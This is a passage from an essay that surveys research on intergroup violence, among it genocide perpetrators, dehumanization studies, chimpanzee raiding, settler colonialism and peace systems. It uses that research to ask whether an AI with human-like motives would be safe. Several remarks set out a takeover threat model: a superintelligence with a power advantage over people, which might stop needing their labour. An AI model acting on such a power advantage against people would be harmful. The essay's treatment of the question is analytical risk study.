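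In every generation the groups meet in pairs. Suppose 50% of group A are fighters and 40% are tolerant, while 30% of group B are fighters and 60% are tolerant.

1. The chance that the meeting is hostile is 1 − (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.76.
2. If it is hostile, the chance of war equals the difference in the share of fighters, 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.
3. If there is a war, A wins with a probability of 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6. Otherwise it ends in a draw.
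4. Either way, about 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If A wins, 2.5 × 0.2 = 50% of B's remaining members die too, and A's children take their places.

Choi and Bowles (2007), in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulate a population in which nobody is altruistic or hostile at the start. Random mutations introduce both traits. Over thousands of generations, the population spends most of its time in one of two conditions. In the peaceful one, nearly everyone is tolerant and selfish, and about a quarter of meetings are hostile. In the warlike one, two thirds of people are parochial altruists, who help their own group and are hostile to outsiders, and three quarters of meetings are hostile. Parochial altruists would have more children if they were selfish or tolerant, but the combination persists because groups with many of them destroy groups with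 few.

Choi and Bowles show only that altruism and hostility could have evolved in this way, and they acknowledge that they have not shown that any such genes exist. Their warlike condition requires war to kill 3.6% of people in each generation. They cite an estimate for early humans of more than three times that rate, but the estimate relies on the same thin evidence that divides the deep-roots and shallow-roots camps. They also point out that teaching can redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders.

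The simulation gives altruism and hostility separate genes, so two traits can evolve together and still be separable, as Byrnes's plan requires.

### Less than human, or guilty?

Killing a neighbour is far more extreme than favouring a compatriot in a game. A common explanation for how people come to do it is dehumanization, in which killers see their victims as less than human and no longer feel ordinary sympathy for them. The psychologists Herbert Kelman and Albert Bandura developed the theory in the 1970s. *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* recounts how Nazi propaganda compared Jews to rats and lice, and Hutu propaganda called Tutsi snakes and cockroaches.

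Critics of the dehumanization explanation think most killers know that their victims are human. Alan Fiske and Tage Rai argue in *Virtuous Violence* (2014) that people usually commit violence because they feel it is right, often as punishment they think the victim deserves. Johannes Lang, who has studied the Nazi camps, argues that guards humiliated prisoners to feel power over another person, which they could not have felt over an object. Propagandists also call their targets criminals and traitors, accusations that only make sense against people.

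Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, propose that dehumanizing victims makes people more likely to hurt them to get something else, such as money (instrumental violence), but not to hurt them because they seem to deserve it (moral violence). Hurting someone for money is easier if the victim seems to have no feelings, but a person who wants to punish needs a victim who chose to do wrong and can suffer for it.

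Researchers ran five experiments on whether people are more willing to harm victims they see as less human. In one, 363 participants imagined that they could anonymously break a man's thumb. Some read only that he was "a man", while others read that he was called John and was ambitious, imaginative, high-strung and insecure. When the reward was $2 million, participants were more willing to hurt the nameless man than John (average ratings of 4.64 and 3.90). When the reason for hurting him was that he recruited poor young women into prostitution, the description made no real difference (4.04 and 4.13). In another experiment, people who saw Iraqi civilians as having less of a mind were more likely to support drone strikes that would kill civilians, but people who saw terrorists that way were not more likely to support strikes on terrorists.

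The thumb experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. Rai and colleagues tested directly whether the description mattered more for money than for punishment, and a difference as large as the one they found would occur by chance 8.6% of the time. FORRT's entry on the paper in an online replication atlas lists one later attempt to repeat the work, in 2024, and records it as successful.

Critics also objected that the definition of dehumanization was too narrow because it covered only the denial of a mind. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) defended this narrowness as a strength in *Reply to Fincher et al*. With other measures of dehumanization, blame and dehumanization seem to go together. *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* found that people who felt more anger, disgust or contempt towards criminals also dehumanized them more.

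Evidence from the Holocaust gives some support to both sides. Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, counted words for mental states in 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda about Jews from 1927 to 1945. In passages about Jews, words about feelings, such as "hurt" and "enjoy", became less common before July 1941, which the researchers treat as the start of the Holocaust, while they became more common in other passages. After the mass killing began, words about thinking and planning became more common in the passages about Jews, especially words that suggested evil plans. So the propagandists first paid less attention to Jews' feelings, then described Jews as cunning enemies.

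These findings are only suggestive. The archive had enough text for just 58 of the 210 months, the changes were small, and one person chose all the passages. Propaganda also shows what officials wanted people to believe, which may not be what the killers believed.

The strongest recent evidence favours the older theory. *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025) combined 120 samples totalling 128,022 people. Many of them had rated how "evolved" a group was on the familiar picture of an ape gradually turning into a man. Dehumanization correlated at 0.35 with support for violence against the group, compared with 0.16 for dislike. In a model that included both, dehumanization still predicted support for violence, but dislike hardly did.

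Nearly all those results came from the United States, Britain and Germany, and most of the studies measured only mild dislike. Landry and colleagues therefore surveyed Americans and people on both sides of the conflicts in Ukraine, in Israel and Gaza, and in India. They measured stronger feelings, such as hatred, and concluded that dehumanization is distinct from dislike and that people often mean it literally. But they studied support for violence, and supporting a massacre is much easier than taking part in one.

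Dehumanization and moral anger can also work together. Landry and colleagues argue that seeing people as subhuman can make them seem too wicked to change, so killing them looks necessary and even righteous. This account seems to fit Nazi antisemitism better than either theory alone. If Fiske and Rai are even partly right, though, moral feelings don't reliably keep people from taking part in mass killing. A person who cares about justice but blames the wrong people may do more harm than someone who doesn't care about it.

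### The people who did the killing

Reserve Police Battalion 101 was a unit of about 500 German policemen, mostly middle-aged, working-class men from Hamburg who had grown up before Hitler took power. On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to kill the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. In tears, he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. The others rounded up the Jews and shot about 1,500 people, mostly women, children and the elderly.

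The historian Christopher Browning reconstructed these events in *Ordinary Men* (1992) from interrogations of 210 battalion members in the 1960s. He estimates that another 10–20% of the men assigned to the firing squads found ways to stop, by hiding or asking for other duties. At least 80% kept shooting, although many were horrified. By the end of 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put another 45,000 on trains to the death camp at Treblinka.

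Fear of punishment is a poor explanation, because Trapp protected the men who refused. Browning adds that no defendant in any postwar trial could document a case of severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. He thinks loyalty to comrades and the wish for their respect mattered more. A man who stepped out left a horrible job to the others and looked like a coward. Most of those who refused said they were too weak for the work, not that it was wrong, and so avoided criticizing the men who went on shooting. One policeman who shot only children told investigators that the man next to him was shooting the mothers, and that he had considered killing the children a release because they could not live without their mothers.

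Daniel Goldhagen used the same records in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and concluded that the men killed willingly, because German culture had taught them to hate Jews. Browning doubts that this explains the killing on its own. A few men from Luxembourg served in the battalion, and the limited evidence about them suggests they behaved like the Germans. Even in Goldhagen's account, the killers were normal members of their society.

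For *The Order of Genocide* (2006), the political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 men in Rwandan prisons who had confessed to taking part in the genocide. They were much like other Hutu men in age, schooling and work. Most told him they had been on good terms with their Tutsi neighbours. They most often said they joined in because of pressure from other Hutu, who threatened to punish anyone who stayed at home. Many also said they had been afraid of the advancing rebels or angry about the president's death. Few mentioned a long-standing hatred of Tutsi. Prisoners have good reason to blame pressure, so these answers probably understate how willing some were. Straus tried to reduce this problem by choosing men who had already been sentenced and so had less to gain from lying.

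Omar McDoom, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, has evidence that depends less on killers' accounts of their motives. In a 2013 study he mapped the homes of 3,426 people in one Rwandan community. A man was more likely to take part in the genocide the more participants there were in his household or neighbourhood. In 2014 McDoom compared the social ties of 116 residents and found that participants knew more people than non-participants did, and in particular more of the other participants. These patterns fit what Straus's prisoners told him, but they do not prove that men pressed their friends to join, since similar people often live near one another.

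Some people in the same places risked their lives to save others. For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed 406 people who had rescued Jews from the Nazis and 126 who had not. Rescuers more often said their parents had taught them that moral duties apply to everyone. But the interviews took place some 40 years later, and knowing they were heroes may have changed how rescuers remembered their childhoods. Circumstances mattered too. Federico Varese and Meir Yaish reanalysed the Oliners' data in 2000 and found that about two thirds of the rescuers had started because someone asked them to.

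Some people in Rwanda both rescued and killed Tutsi. The sociologist Aliza Luft has described men who hid a Tutsi friend or relative and went out to kill other Tutsi. These men could clearly sympathise with Tutsi, but their sympathy depended on a personal tie.

### Were the killers psychopaths?

Psychopaths feel little sympathy or guilt, so they are an exception to step 1 of the argument from history, which assumes that people have sympathy in common. If psychopaths committed the atrocities, history would be evidence only about how people act without sympathy, and an AI that had sympathy might still be safe.

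Psychopaths are too rare to make up most of the killers in a case like Rwanda. They are around 1% of adults, though estimates vary with the test. Straus puts the number of killers in Rwanda at 175,000 to 210,000, or 14–17% of adult Hutu men. Even if 2% of adult Hutu men were psychopaths and all of them took part, they would have been at most about one killer in seven.

The killers' reactions also don't fit psychopathy. Many of the men who shot Jewish civilians felt revulsion and trauma afterwards, according to Landry and colleagues, who suspect that propagandists portrayed Jews as evil partly to ease such feelings. In their 2025 survey analysis, dehumanization still predicted support for violence after they controlled for psychopathy, sadism and similar traits.

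A few cruel people can do great harm if they lead an army or a militia, and Straus thinks a zealous minority did a large share of the killing in Rwanda. Without such people, some massacres might never have started. Byrnes's plan to build an AI that doesn't enjoy an enemy's suffering would therefore remove a real danger. But the cruel minority needed many others to man roadblocks and search houses, and people who had no wish to see anyone suffer helped them do it.

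### Were they only mistaken?

Killers often hold false beliefs. Many Germans thought that Jews were directing the Soviet war effort, and many Hutu thought that their Tutsi neighbours were about to murder them. Perhaps, then, human motives are safe and bad information is the problem. Someone who makes this objection accepts step 1 but disputes the inference to step 3. Human groups have never had an accurate picture of one another, so history doesn't show how beings with an evolved psychology would act if they did.

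False beliefs are part of the reason. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) studied RTLM, a Rwandan radio station that urged Hutu to kill Tutsi. He estimated its effect by comparing villages where hills blocked the signal with nearby villages that could receive it. He concluded that the broadcasts caused about 10% of participation in the genocide, or roughly 50,000 participants. The total effect of false beliefs could be larger, because people also heard the same claims from officials and neighbours.

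But people accept some false beliefs more readily than others. According to *The (moral) language of hate*, propaganda can increase support for violence by recalling old conflicts, portraying the in-group as a victim, or promising revenge. A story about past wrongs to the Hutu would hardly move a listener who did not care about Hutu. The loyalty and fear that make people protect their families also make them receptive to claims that someone is about to attack them. In a 2020 study of American voters, Samantha Moore-Berg and colleagues found that both Democrats and Republicans thought the other party disliked and dehumanized them far more than it did. If ignorance were the only cause of such errors, people should underestimate outsiders' hostility as often as they overestimate it.

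False beliefs can also be convenient. A man who wants his neighbour's cattle has a motive to believe that the neighbour is a traitor, and the motive is stronger if he has already killed. The Nazi propaganda fits this pattern, since words about evil intentions became more common after the mass shootings had begun. But the timing is weak evidence, because Germany's war was also going worse by then.

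People with the same motives can respond differently to the same propaganda. Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) found that Nazi radio increased hostility to Jews in German districts with a history of antisemitism, but reduced it in districts with little such history. Listeners in both kinds of district presumably had the same evolved fears and loyalties, so what they had learned from their parents and neighbours must have made the difference. People with human motives can therefore resist this kind of propaganda.

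Other atrocities did not depend on false beliefs. The Māori who invaded the Chatham Islands wanted land, and nothing suggests that they thought the Moriori were dangerous. Even in Rwanda, some of the worst arguments began with a fact. People who wanted to kill Tutsi children pointed out that Paul Kagame, the rebel leader, had himself left Rwanda as a small child. Correcting the facts would not have answered them, because they had the facts right and were willing to kill children to be safer.

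## What happens when one group is far stronger than another?

The Rwandans who killed Tutsi children in 1994 and the Māori who enslaved the Moriori attacked people who could hardly hurt them in return. In a power imbalance like this, one side is so much stronger that it can attack at little risk to itself. A superintelligence would probably have that kind of advantage over people, so it matters how stronger human groups have treated weaker ones.

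### Killing when it is safe

Richard Wrangham's *Evolution of Coalitionary Killing* (1999) set out the best-known theory of why imbalances of strength between groups are dangerous, the imbalance-of-power hypothesis. It holds that natural selection favoured a tendency to kill members of neighbouring groups when the killers could do so safely.

Wrangham and Glowacki (2012), in *Intergroup Aggression in Chimpanzees and War in Nomadic Hunter-Gatherers*, explain that two conditions must hold for groups to attack much weaker neighbours. Groups must defend territories, so that weakening the neighbours brings more land and food. Their members must also split into parties of changing size, so that a large party sometimes meets a lone neighbour. Chimpanzees and human foragers meet both conditions, and most animals don't.

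An attack is worthwhile for the attacker when its benefit *b* is greater than *r* × *c*, where *r* is the attacker's chance of being injured and *c* is the harm the injury would do. Suppose *c* is 100. In an even fight where *r* is 0.3, the benefit has to be more than 30. If eight attackers hold down one victim and *r* drops to 0.001, any benefit above 0.1 is enough. A group may therefore kill for gains too small to justify an even fight.

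*Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014) compiles records of 152 killings by chimpanzees. Researchers saw 58 of them and inferred or suspected the rest. In 30 killings between groups, researchers knew the numbers on both sides. The attackers typically outnumbered the defenders by eight to one, with a range of 1 to 32 attackers per defender.

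A list of killings could exaggerate this pattern, because evenly matched fights might be common and leave nobody dead. But observers have also watched evenly matched parties meet, and according to Wrangham and Glowacki, the chimpanzees scream, charge and retreat, and seldom touch each other. When chimpanzees do kill, the attackers come away with scratches at worst.

Chimpanzees also seem to judge numbers before they act. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* describes experiments in which researchers played a strange male's call from a loudspeaker. Only parties with at least three adult males approached the loudspeaker. The results suggest that chimpanzees will confront rivals they outnumber by about 1.5 to one, which is much smaller than their usual advantage when they kill.

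A group that is weaker overall can still find someone it can kill safely. In the split at Ngogo, the smaller Western group did the attacking, but its attackers had the advantage when they struck. *Why chimp friends turned into foes in an unprecedented 'civil war'* (Larson, 2026) describes how a patrol of about 13 found a male named Basie late one day in 2019. Ten of them piled onto him and bit him, and he died of his wounds.

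A group can also benefit from killing its neighbours. Before the split, the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 members of other groups between 1998 and 2008, then expanded their territory by 22%. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compares the three years before the expansion with the three years after. Births rose from 15 to 37, and an infant's chance of dying before age three fell from 41% to 8%. Trees in the territory were not bearing more fruit than before, so a run of good harvests probably wasn't the reason. However, the comparison covers only one group and one expansion.

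### Raids between small societies

Human raiders also prefer victims who can't fight back. They usually ambush one or two people fetching water or leaving the village in the morning. The Waorani of Ecuador had the highest rate of violent death recorded in any human population, with violence causing 54% of men's deaths and 39% of women's. Yet when anthropologists collected the complete raiding histories of 95 Waorani warriors, they found no report of an attacker being killed or badly hurt.

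Raiding could also be dangerous for the attackers. Wrangham and Glowacki cite a study of 58 fights between societies in western Alaska, in which the attackers won 40 and lost 16. Almost everyone on the losing side usually died, including raiders whom the defenders had spotted on the way. These figures come from survivors' memories and may be biased, but human raiders probably ran greater risks than chimpanzees do.

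Wrangham and Glowacki think people take those risks because their societies honour brave warriors and ridicule cowards, and that humans didn't evolve a greater taste for dangerous fighting than chimpanzees did. Choi and Bowles's simulation instead assumes that people evolved a willingness to die for their group. If Wrangham and Glowacki are right, an attacker who faces no danger doesn't need that kind of altruism, or much loyalty.

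The hypothesis explains when a strong group can attack with little risk to itself. It explains less about whether the group will want to attack, and most strong groups have weak neighbours whom they leave alone for long periods.

### Peaceful peoples with dangerous neighbours

Some of the peoples whom anthropologists cite as examples of peace were surrounded by stronger neighbours. Glowacki (2024), in *The evolution of peace*, lists the Semai and Batek of Malaysia, the Hadza and Mbuti of Africa and several others. The anthropologist Jürg Helbling calls such groups "enclaves". They retreated into forests and mountains, and their neighbours would have punished any attack heavily.

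*Spotted Doves at War* (Dentan, 1999) traces the Semai's peacefulness to slave raiders who attacked their villages and stole their children. Dentan recorded an old headman's story of a war against invaders from Sumatra, in which the Semai first begged for mercy and later ambushed the invaders day and night with poisoned darts. The story includes men who turn into bees and giant carp, so it is poor evidence about particular battles. But Dentan concludes that the Semai once fought, and that they began to flee instead when they could not stop the raids. One Semai man aimed an imaginary rifle and said, "If we had weapons, we'd drive the Malays off our land."

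During the communist insurgency of the 1950s, the British gave some Semai weapons. Dentan's 1968 book on the Semai described soldiers who became "drunk" with blood after insurgents killed their relatives, and other writers took this as proof that peaceful people turn savage once they are armed. In 1987 Dentan and Clayton Robarchek called that reading a myth, so the episode is weak evidence either way.

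Douglas Fry, who defends the shallow-roots view, doubts that fear is the whole explanation. In his review *Robert Knox Dentan, Overwhelming Terror* (2010), he suggests that the Semai may have been peaceful before the slavers came, and points out that other societies became nonviolent without any such threat. Evidence from the Batek partly supports him. When the anthropologist Kirk Endicott asked a Batek man why his ancestors had not shot the slave raiders, the man was shocked and answered, "Because it would kill them," according to Peaceful Societies' *Batek*.

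That man clearly held a moral objection to killing, whatever its origin. A rule that began as prudence can become a sincere belief after a few generations, and the Moriori kept theirs even when they outnumbered their attackers. So fear probably explains part of the Semai's peacefulness, but nobody can say how much. Good behaviour by a group that can't win a fight is weak evidence about what it would do if it could, and the same applies to an AI that people could still switch off.

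### Land or labour

When a stronger group wants something from a weaker one, what it wants affects how it treats them. The historian Patrick Wolfe distinguished colonists who need the inhabitants' labour from settlers who need their land. In The Pinky Show's interview *What is settler colonialism?*, he explained that slave owners go to great lengths to keep their slaves alive because the slaves are valuable. Settlers want only the land, and the native people living on it are in the way.

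Wolfe (2006), in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, calls this the "logic of elimination". He describes settler colonialism as "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal", because settlers can also remove a people by driving them out or absorbing them. This broad definition makes the theory more accurate but harder to refute, since almost anything settlers do to the inhabitants, except leave them in possession of their land, can count as elimination.

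California allows a fairly direct test, because outsiders there wanted mainly labour before 1848 and mainly land and gold afterwards. USC Shoah Foundation's *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians*, which summarises a lecture by a historian of the killings, reports that only 13,000 to 14,000 non-Indians lived in California before the gold rush. Indians worked for them as field hands and cowboys. By 1860 there were more than 360,000 newcomers.

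Between 1846 and 1873, California's Indian population fell from about 150,000 to 30,000. The historian Benjamin Madley counts 370 massacres, and estimates that vigilantes, militiamen and soldiers killed between 9,492 and 16,094 Indians, while Indians killed fewer than 1,500 non-Indians. In one attack on the Tolowa people, 116 militiamen killed hundreds and had one casualty. In 1851 the governor told the legislature that a "war of extermination" would continue. According to UCLA's page on Madley's book *An American Genocide*, the state and federal governments spent at least $1.7 million on the campaigns.

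Direct killing accounted for about 8–13% of the loss. Disease, hunger and forced removal caused most of the rest, but officials contributed to those too. Around 1860, workers on the Round Valley Reservation received as little as 160–390 calories a day, although the reservation owned hundreds of cattle they were not allowed to eat.

Historians commonly estimate that 310,000 Indians lived in California in 1769, when Spain began to build missions that depended on their labour. By 1846 the population had halved, mostly because of disease. That is a loss of about 0.9% a year, compared with nearly 6% a year from 1846 to 1873. Wolfe would predict roughly this difference, but the gold rush also brought a new government and far more armed men, and their effects are hard to separate from those of the demand for land.

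Two details fit his theory less well. The newcomers also wanted labour, and in 1860 the legislature legalised the indenture of Indians, which led to slave raids. And in 1849, vigilantes who set out to avenge two murdered ranchers began by killing Indians who worked on farms in the Napa and Sonoma valleys. The ranchers who employed those workers had a reason to keep them alive that the vigilantes did not share.

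Dutch rule on Java had a very different outcome. *Settler Colonialism as a Structure?* (Zwiers, 2025) describes Johannes van den Bosch, an officer who bought a plantation on Java early in the nineteenth century and grew rice there with free and enslaved workers. He thought local people did nothing but "waste their time". As governor-general from 1830, he required villages across Java to grow coffee, sugar and indigo for the Dutch treasury. Famines around 1850 killed tens of thousands of people in districts where these demands were heavy. Yet Java's recorded population rose from about 7 million in 1830 to about 28 million in 1900. Even if the first figure is too low, the Javanese population clearly did not collapse as that of the California Indians did.

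The colonizers despised the inhabitants in both places, so contempt can't explain the difference. Besides the demand for labour, other things also protected the Javanese. They had long been exposed to most of the diseases that devastated the Americas, and they outnumbered the Dutch so heavily that the Dutch could never have replaced them.

Being useful also does little to protect workers when they are easy to replace or their master wants a quick profit. Caribbean sugar planters worked many slaves to death because they could buy more from Africa. In the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled from 1885 to 1908, the rubber trade depended entirely on local labour. Agents took women hostage to make their husbands collect rubber, and soldiers shot or mutilated people in villages that collected too little. There was no census, so nobody knows the toll, but historians generally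 estimate that the population fell by millions.

The strong are most likely to destroy or expel the weak when they want the land and do not need the people on it. They tend to exploit people whose work they need, and how brutally they do so depends partly on how hard those people are to replace. Where they want neither land nor labour, they often leave people alone. This pattern is worrying for anyone who might live beside machines that could do all human work, because one of the main reasons the strong have kept the weak alive is that they needed their labour.

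### Does power corrupt?

So far, this section has treated power only as an opportunity for people to act on motives they already have. Lord Acton went further when he wrote that "power tends to corrupt," meaning that having power changes people for the worse. If he was right, an AI with human-like motivations might be kind while it was weak and become less kind as it gained power.

In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues tested whether having more power makes leaders more corrupt. They made some participants leaders, who divided real money between themselves and their followers. They counted a leader's choice as corrupt if it increased his or her own earnings but reduced the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 people, they varied how many followers each leader had and how many ways the leader could divide the money. Leaders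 with more followers were more corrupt, and so were leaders with more choices.

The second experiment, with 240 people, followed leaders over repeated decisions. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders who had started with high testosterone. People who scored higher on honesty were less corrupt at first, but this did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on.

The second result is closer to what Acton meant, because greater temptation could explain the first without any change of character: a leader with more options had more chances to take money. The testosterone finding needs particular caution because it comes from one sample, and a well-known earlier study of power and hormones failed to replicate. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that 42 people who held expansive "power poses" had higher testosterone afterwards and took more risks. Eva Ranehill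 and colleagues repeated the test with 200 people in 2015 and found neither effect.

Another famous experiment seemed to show that power makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked 57 people to write about either a time they had power over someone or a time someone had power over them, and then to draw a letter E on their foreheads. Of those who had written about having power, 33% drew it so it looked right to themselves and backwards to others, compared with 12% of the rest. Many Labs 3, a project that repeated ten psychology experiments with more than 3,000 people, found no such effect.

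The Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, has also lost much of its credibility. Recordings show that the organisers coached the guards to be tough. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran a similar study for the BBC without such coaching, published in 2006. The guards were reluctant to use their power, and the prisoners overthrew them.

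Power may also affect different people in opposite ways. In 2012 Katherine DeCelles and colleagues let students take up to 10 points each from a shared pool. Among students who had first written about having power, those who cared little about being moral took about 7.5 points, and those who cared a lot took about 5.5. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 either way. This experiment used nearly the same writing task as the one that failed in Many Labs 3, so it is also weak evidence.

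The experiments are decent evidence that people with more power over others' money take more of it. They are much weaker evidence that power changes the person. The first effect is less of a problem for Byrnes's hope of selecting kind motives than the second would be, because an AI that didn't want to take advantage of people would not be tempted by the opportunity.

### Strong parties that held back

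North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, belongs to India and is home to perhaps 50 to 200 people. They hunt and fish with bows and spears, and they attack most outsiders who land. India has more than 1.4 billion people and a navy, and could easily take the island by force.

India forbids anyone to go within five nautical miles of North Sentinel Island. In 2006 islanders killed two Indian fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore, and in 2018 they killed John Chau, an American who had come to convert them. India did not punish anyone on the island for either attack, and gave up trying to recover Chau's body. In 2025 police arrested another American, who had landed briefly and left a coconut and a can of Diet Coke.

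India's government once sought contact with the islanders. From 1967 its expeditions brought gifts, and in 1991 islanders waded out to take coconuts from the visitors' hands. The government ended these trips in the 1990s, largely because anthropologists and officials had come to see contact as dangerous to the islanders. They knew what had happened on nearby Great Andaman, where about 4,950 people lived in eleven societies in 1858, before epidemics of smallpox and measles. Ten of those societies now have only about 50 descendants in total. The eleventh, the Jarawa, kept outsiders at a distance for much longer and still number several hundred.

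Self-interest explains only part of this restraint, and fear explains none of it. The island is small, has no natural harbour, and contains nothing that India badly needs, so India loses little by leaving it alone. But India also pays for patrols, arrests trespassers and accepts the deaths of its own citizens. This is hard to explain unless some people in government and the public care whether the islanders survive, or want India to be a country that does not destroy them. Sympathy and the wish for approval are human motives too, so the case supports people who hope for human-like AI.

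Brazil is a harder test because loggers and miners want the land where its uncontacted peoples live. Since 1987, the government's policy has been to protect these peoples' territories and not to seek contact, after officials saw earlier contacts kill many people through disease. Enforcement has varied between governments. The state's restraint has mattered, but illegal loggers and miners, who are also stronger than the uncontacted peoples, still get in.

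India faces a similar test on Great Nicobar, some 500 kilometres south of North Sentinel. A few hundred Shompen, most of whom avoid outsiders, live in the island's forests. Great Nicobar lies close to one of the world's busiest shipping routes, and in 2022 the government approved a container port, an airport, a power plant and a new town there. It says the project will not displace the Shompen. Critics, including a group of genocide scholars, warn that so many settlers could bring diseases that wipe out the Shompen.

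## Which institutions have kept groups from fighting?

The Sentinelese and the Shompen depend on India's willingness to leave them alone. Most groups have also been able to rely on institutions such as a court, a council of elders, a market or a foreign army. Such institutions may explain why people with the same evolved psychology live peacefully in some places and massacre each other in others. If they do, people living beside an AI with human-like motivations could not rely on those motivations alone and would need such institutions too.

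### Peace as an invention

Glowacki argues that humans evolved the ability to cooperate with other groups but had to invent peace. He considers groups to be at peace only if their members meet regularly, expect to come to no harm and settle their disputes without violence. Two groups that avoid each other are not at peace in this sense, and neither are the Semai if fear of their neighbours keeps them from fighting.

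Peace is hard to achieve in small societies without chiefs because a few people can gain from war while the rest of their group suffers for it. Young raiders win status and sometimes cattle. The victims' relatives seldom know who the attackers were, so they take revenge on any member of the raiders' group. The whole group also loses trade, and its herders abandon good pasture near the border. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by acting selfishly although everyone would be better off if nobody did.

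Glowacki thinks lasting peace requires four things:

1. People must be able to tolerate strangers, as humans and bonobos can and chimpanzees mostly cannot.
2. Both groups must gain from contact, for example through trade or by sharing water in a drought.
3. Each group must have norms against attacking the other and must punish members who break them.
4. The groups must have a way to end a quarrel after someone gets hurt. This usually means paying compensation and showing that the attacker acted alone.

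Leaders and outside mediators make the last two much easier, but small egalitarian societies often have neither.

The punishments can be harsh. When about 150 young Daasanach men in Ethiopia planned an attack, the older men beat them with sticks until they gave it up. The Curripaco of the Amazon executed a relative who had killed an outsider, to prevent a series of revenge killings. An elder of the Erbore, another Ethiopian people, said he had handed over one of "our sons" for their enemies to kill. A group that relied only on ordinary love and loyalty would probably protect a member who had killed an outsider rather than punish him.

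Even a carefully made peace can collapse quickly. In August 2011 the Daasanach and their neighbours the Hamar held two peace meetings, where they buried weapons and elders hung the fat of each other's sheep around their necks. They were already grazing cattle together and visiting each other without much fear. On 17 September a Daasanach man shot a Hamar man at a shared watering hole. A week later five young Hamar men killed a young Daasanach herder in revenge.

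Glowacki finds no good evidence of the necessary institutions before about 100,000 years ago, although groups were probably trading much earlier. He also finds it ironic that the norms, leaders and sense of belonging to a group that let people keep peace with their neighbours also let them raise armies. For example, a society can use the same powers to punish both raiders and deserters.

In one of several objections published alongside his article, Sarah Mathew and Matthew Zefferman describe the Turkana of Kenya, more than a million herders in 18 territorial groups that trade, intermarry and negotiate over pasture. Yet in the area where the two researchers work, about half of all deaths among adult men come from fighting other peoples. Turkana norms honour men who kill outsiders, so the rewards that Glowacki treats as an obstacle to peace are partly a product of norms. Mathew and Zefferman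 ask why a society could not drop those norms instead of inventing new ones to counter them. Glowacki replies that raiding doesn't need norms, since chimpanzees raid without any. Dropping the norms would take away a warrior's prestige, but men could still gain by stealing cattle.

Julien Lie-Panis and Jean-Baptiste André raise a different problem, which is that the people who run an institution may use it for their own benefit. Glowacki knew one such man, an elder whom aid organisations regarded as an advocate for peace. Several times he returned from a peace meeting and soon urged his people to attack their neighbours, and he eventually died leading a raid. Lie-Panis and André think reputation can solve the problem, because leaders who serve only themselves risk losing a valuable position, but Glowacki doubts that reputation is enough.

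Some of the abilities that help people make peace also help them fight. The philosopher Michael Antony thinks this irony is weaker than it sounds, because not all of those abilities may help people fight. People might still find institutions that prevent war without making it deadlier. The political scientist Rose McDermott doubts that lessons from small societies apply to modern states at all, since large bureaucracies and modern weapons change who bears the risks of war.

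### Neighbours that do not fight each other

Some neighbouring societies have kept the peace for centuries. The five Nordic countries have not fought one another since 1815, and Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905 without a war. Five Iroquois peoples in what is now New York State ended a long series of wars by forming a confederacy with a common council. Ten tribes on the upper Xingu River in Brazil, speaking languages from four families, trade, intermarry and hold ceremonies together.

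Fry, Souillac and colleagues (2021), in *Societies within peace systems avoid war and build positive intergroup relationships*, call such clusters "peace systems". They found 16 well-documented examples and compared them with 30 cases chosen at random from a standard sample of the world's cultures. They scored each case from 1 (none) to 4 (strong or many) on features that might promote peace:

| Feature | Peace systems | Comparison cases |
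|---|---|---|
| Values and norms against war | 3.67 | 2.84 |
| Shared identity above the local one | 3.06 | 2.25 |
| Leaders who promote peace | 3.05 | 2.61 |
| Dependence on one another | 3.01 | 2.33 |
| Shared governing institutions | 2.91 | 2.47 |
| Ways of managing conflict | 2.78 | 2.55 |

The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. Fry and colleagues suggest that shared institutions may matter mainly in larger and more complex societies. They also used machine learning to rank the features by how well each helped distinguish the two kinds of case, and norms against war ranked first by a wide margin.

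That ranking does not show that norms cause peace, because people who have not fought their neighbours for generations may come to think that war is wrong. Fry and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with trade. The Iroquois peoples hardly traded with each other before they formed their confederacy, and Italy united politically before its economy did. The European Union (EU) is the only clear case they know of in which the founders set out to create economic dependence in order to prevent war.

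Many peace systems also began with a common enemy. Fear of Austria helped unite Italy, and foreign threats pushed the Swiss cantons together. Peace inside a system therefore doesn't mean peace with outsiders. In 1648 and 1649, Iroquois armies destroyed the confederacy of the Huron, who spoke a related language. Humanity could unite against an AI in the same way, but that would not make the AI a member of the peace system.

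Every study of institutions has to deal with the possibility that peace came before the institution. Suppose 50 pairs of countries are friendly and each has a 2% chance of war, while another 50 are hostile and each has a 20% chance. Trade has no effect on these chances, but 40 of the friendly pairs trade and only 10 of the hostile ones do. The average risk is then 5.6% for pairs that trade and 16.4% for pairs that don't, so trade would seem to cut the risk of war by two thirds.

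### Punishing one's own side

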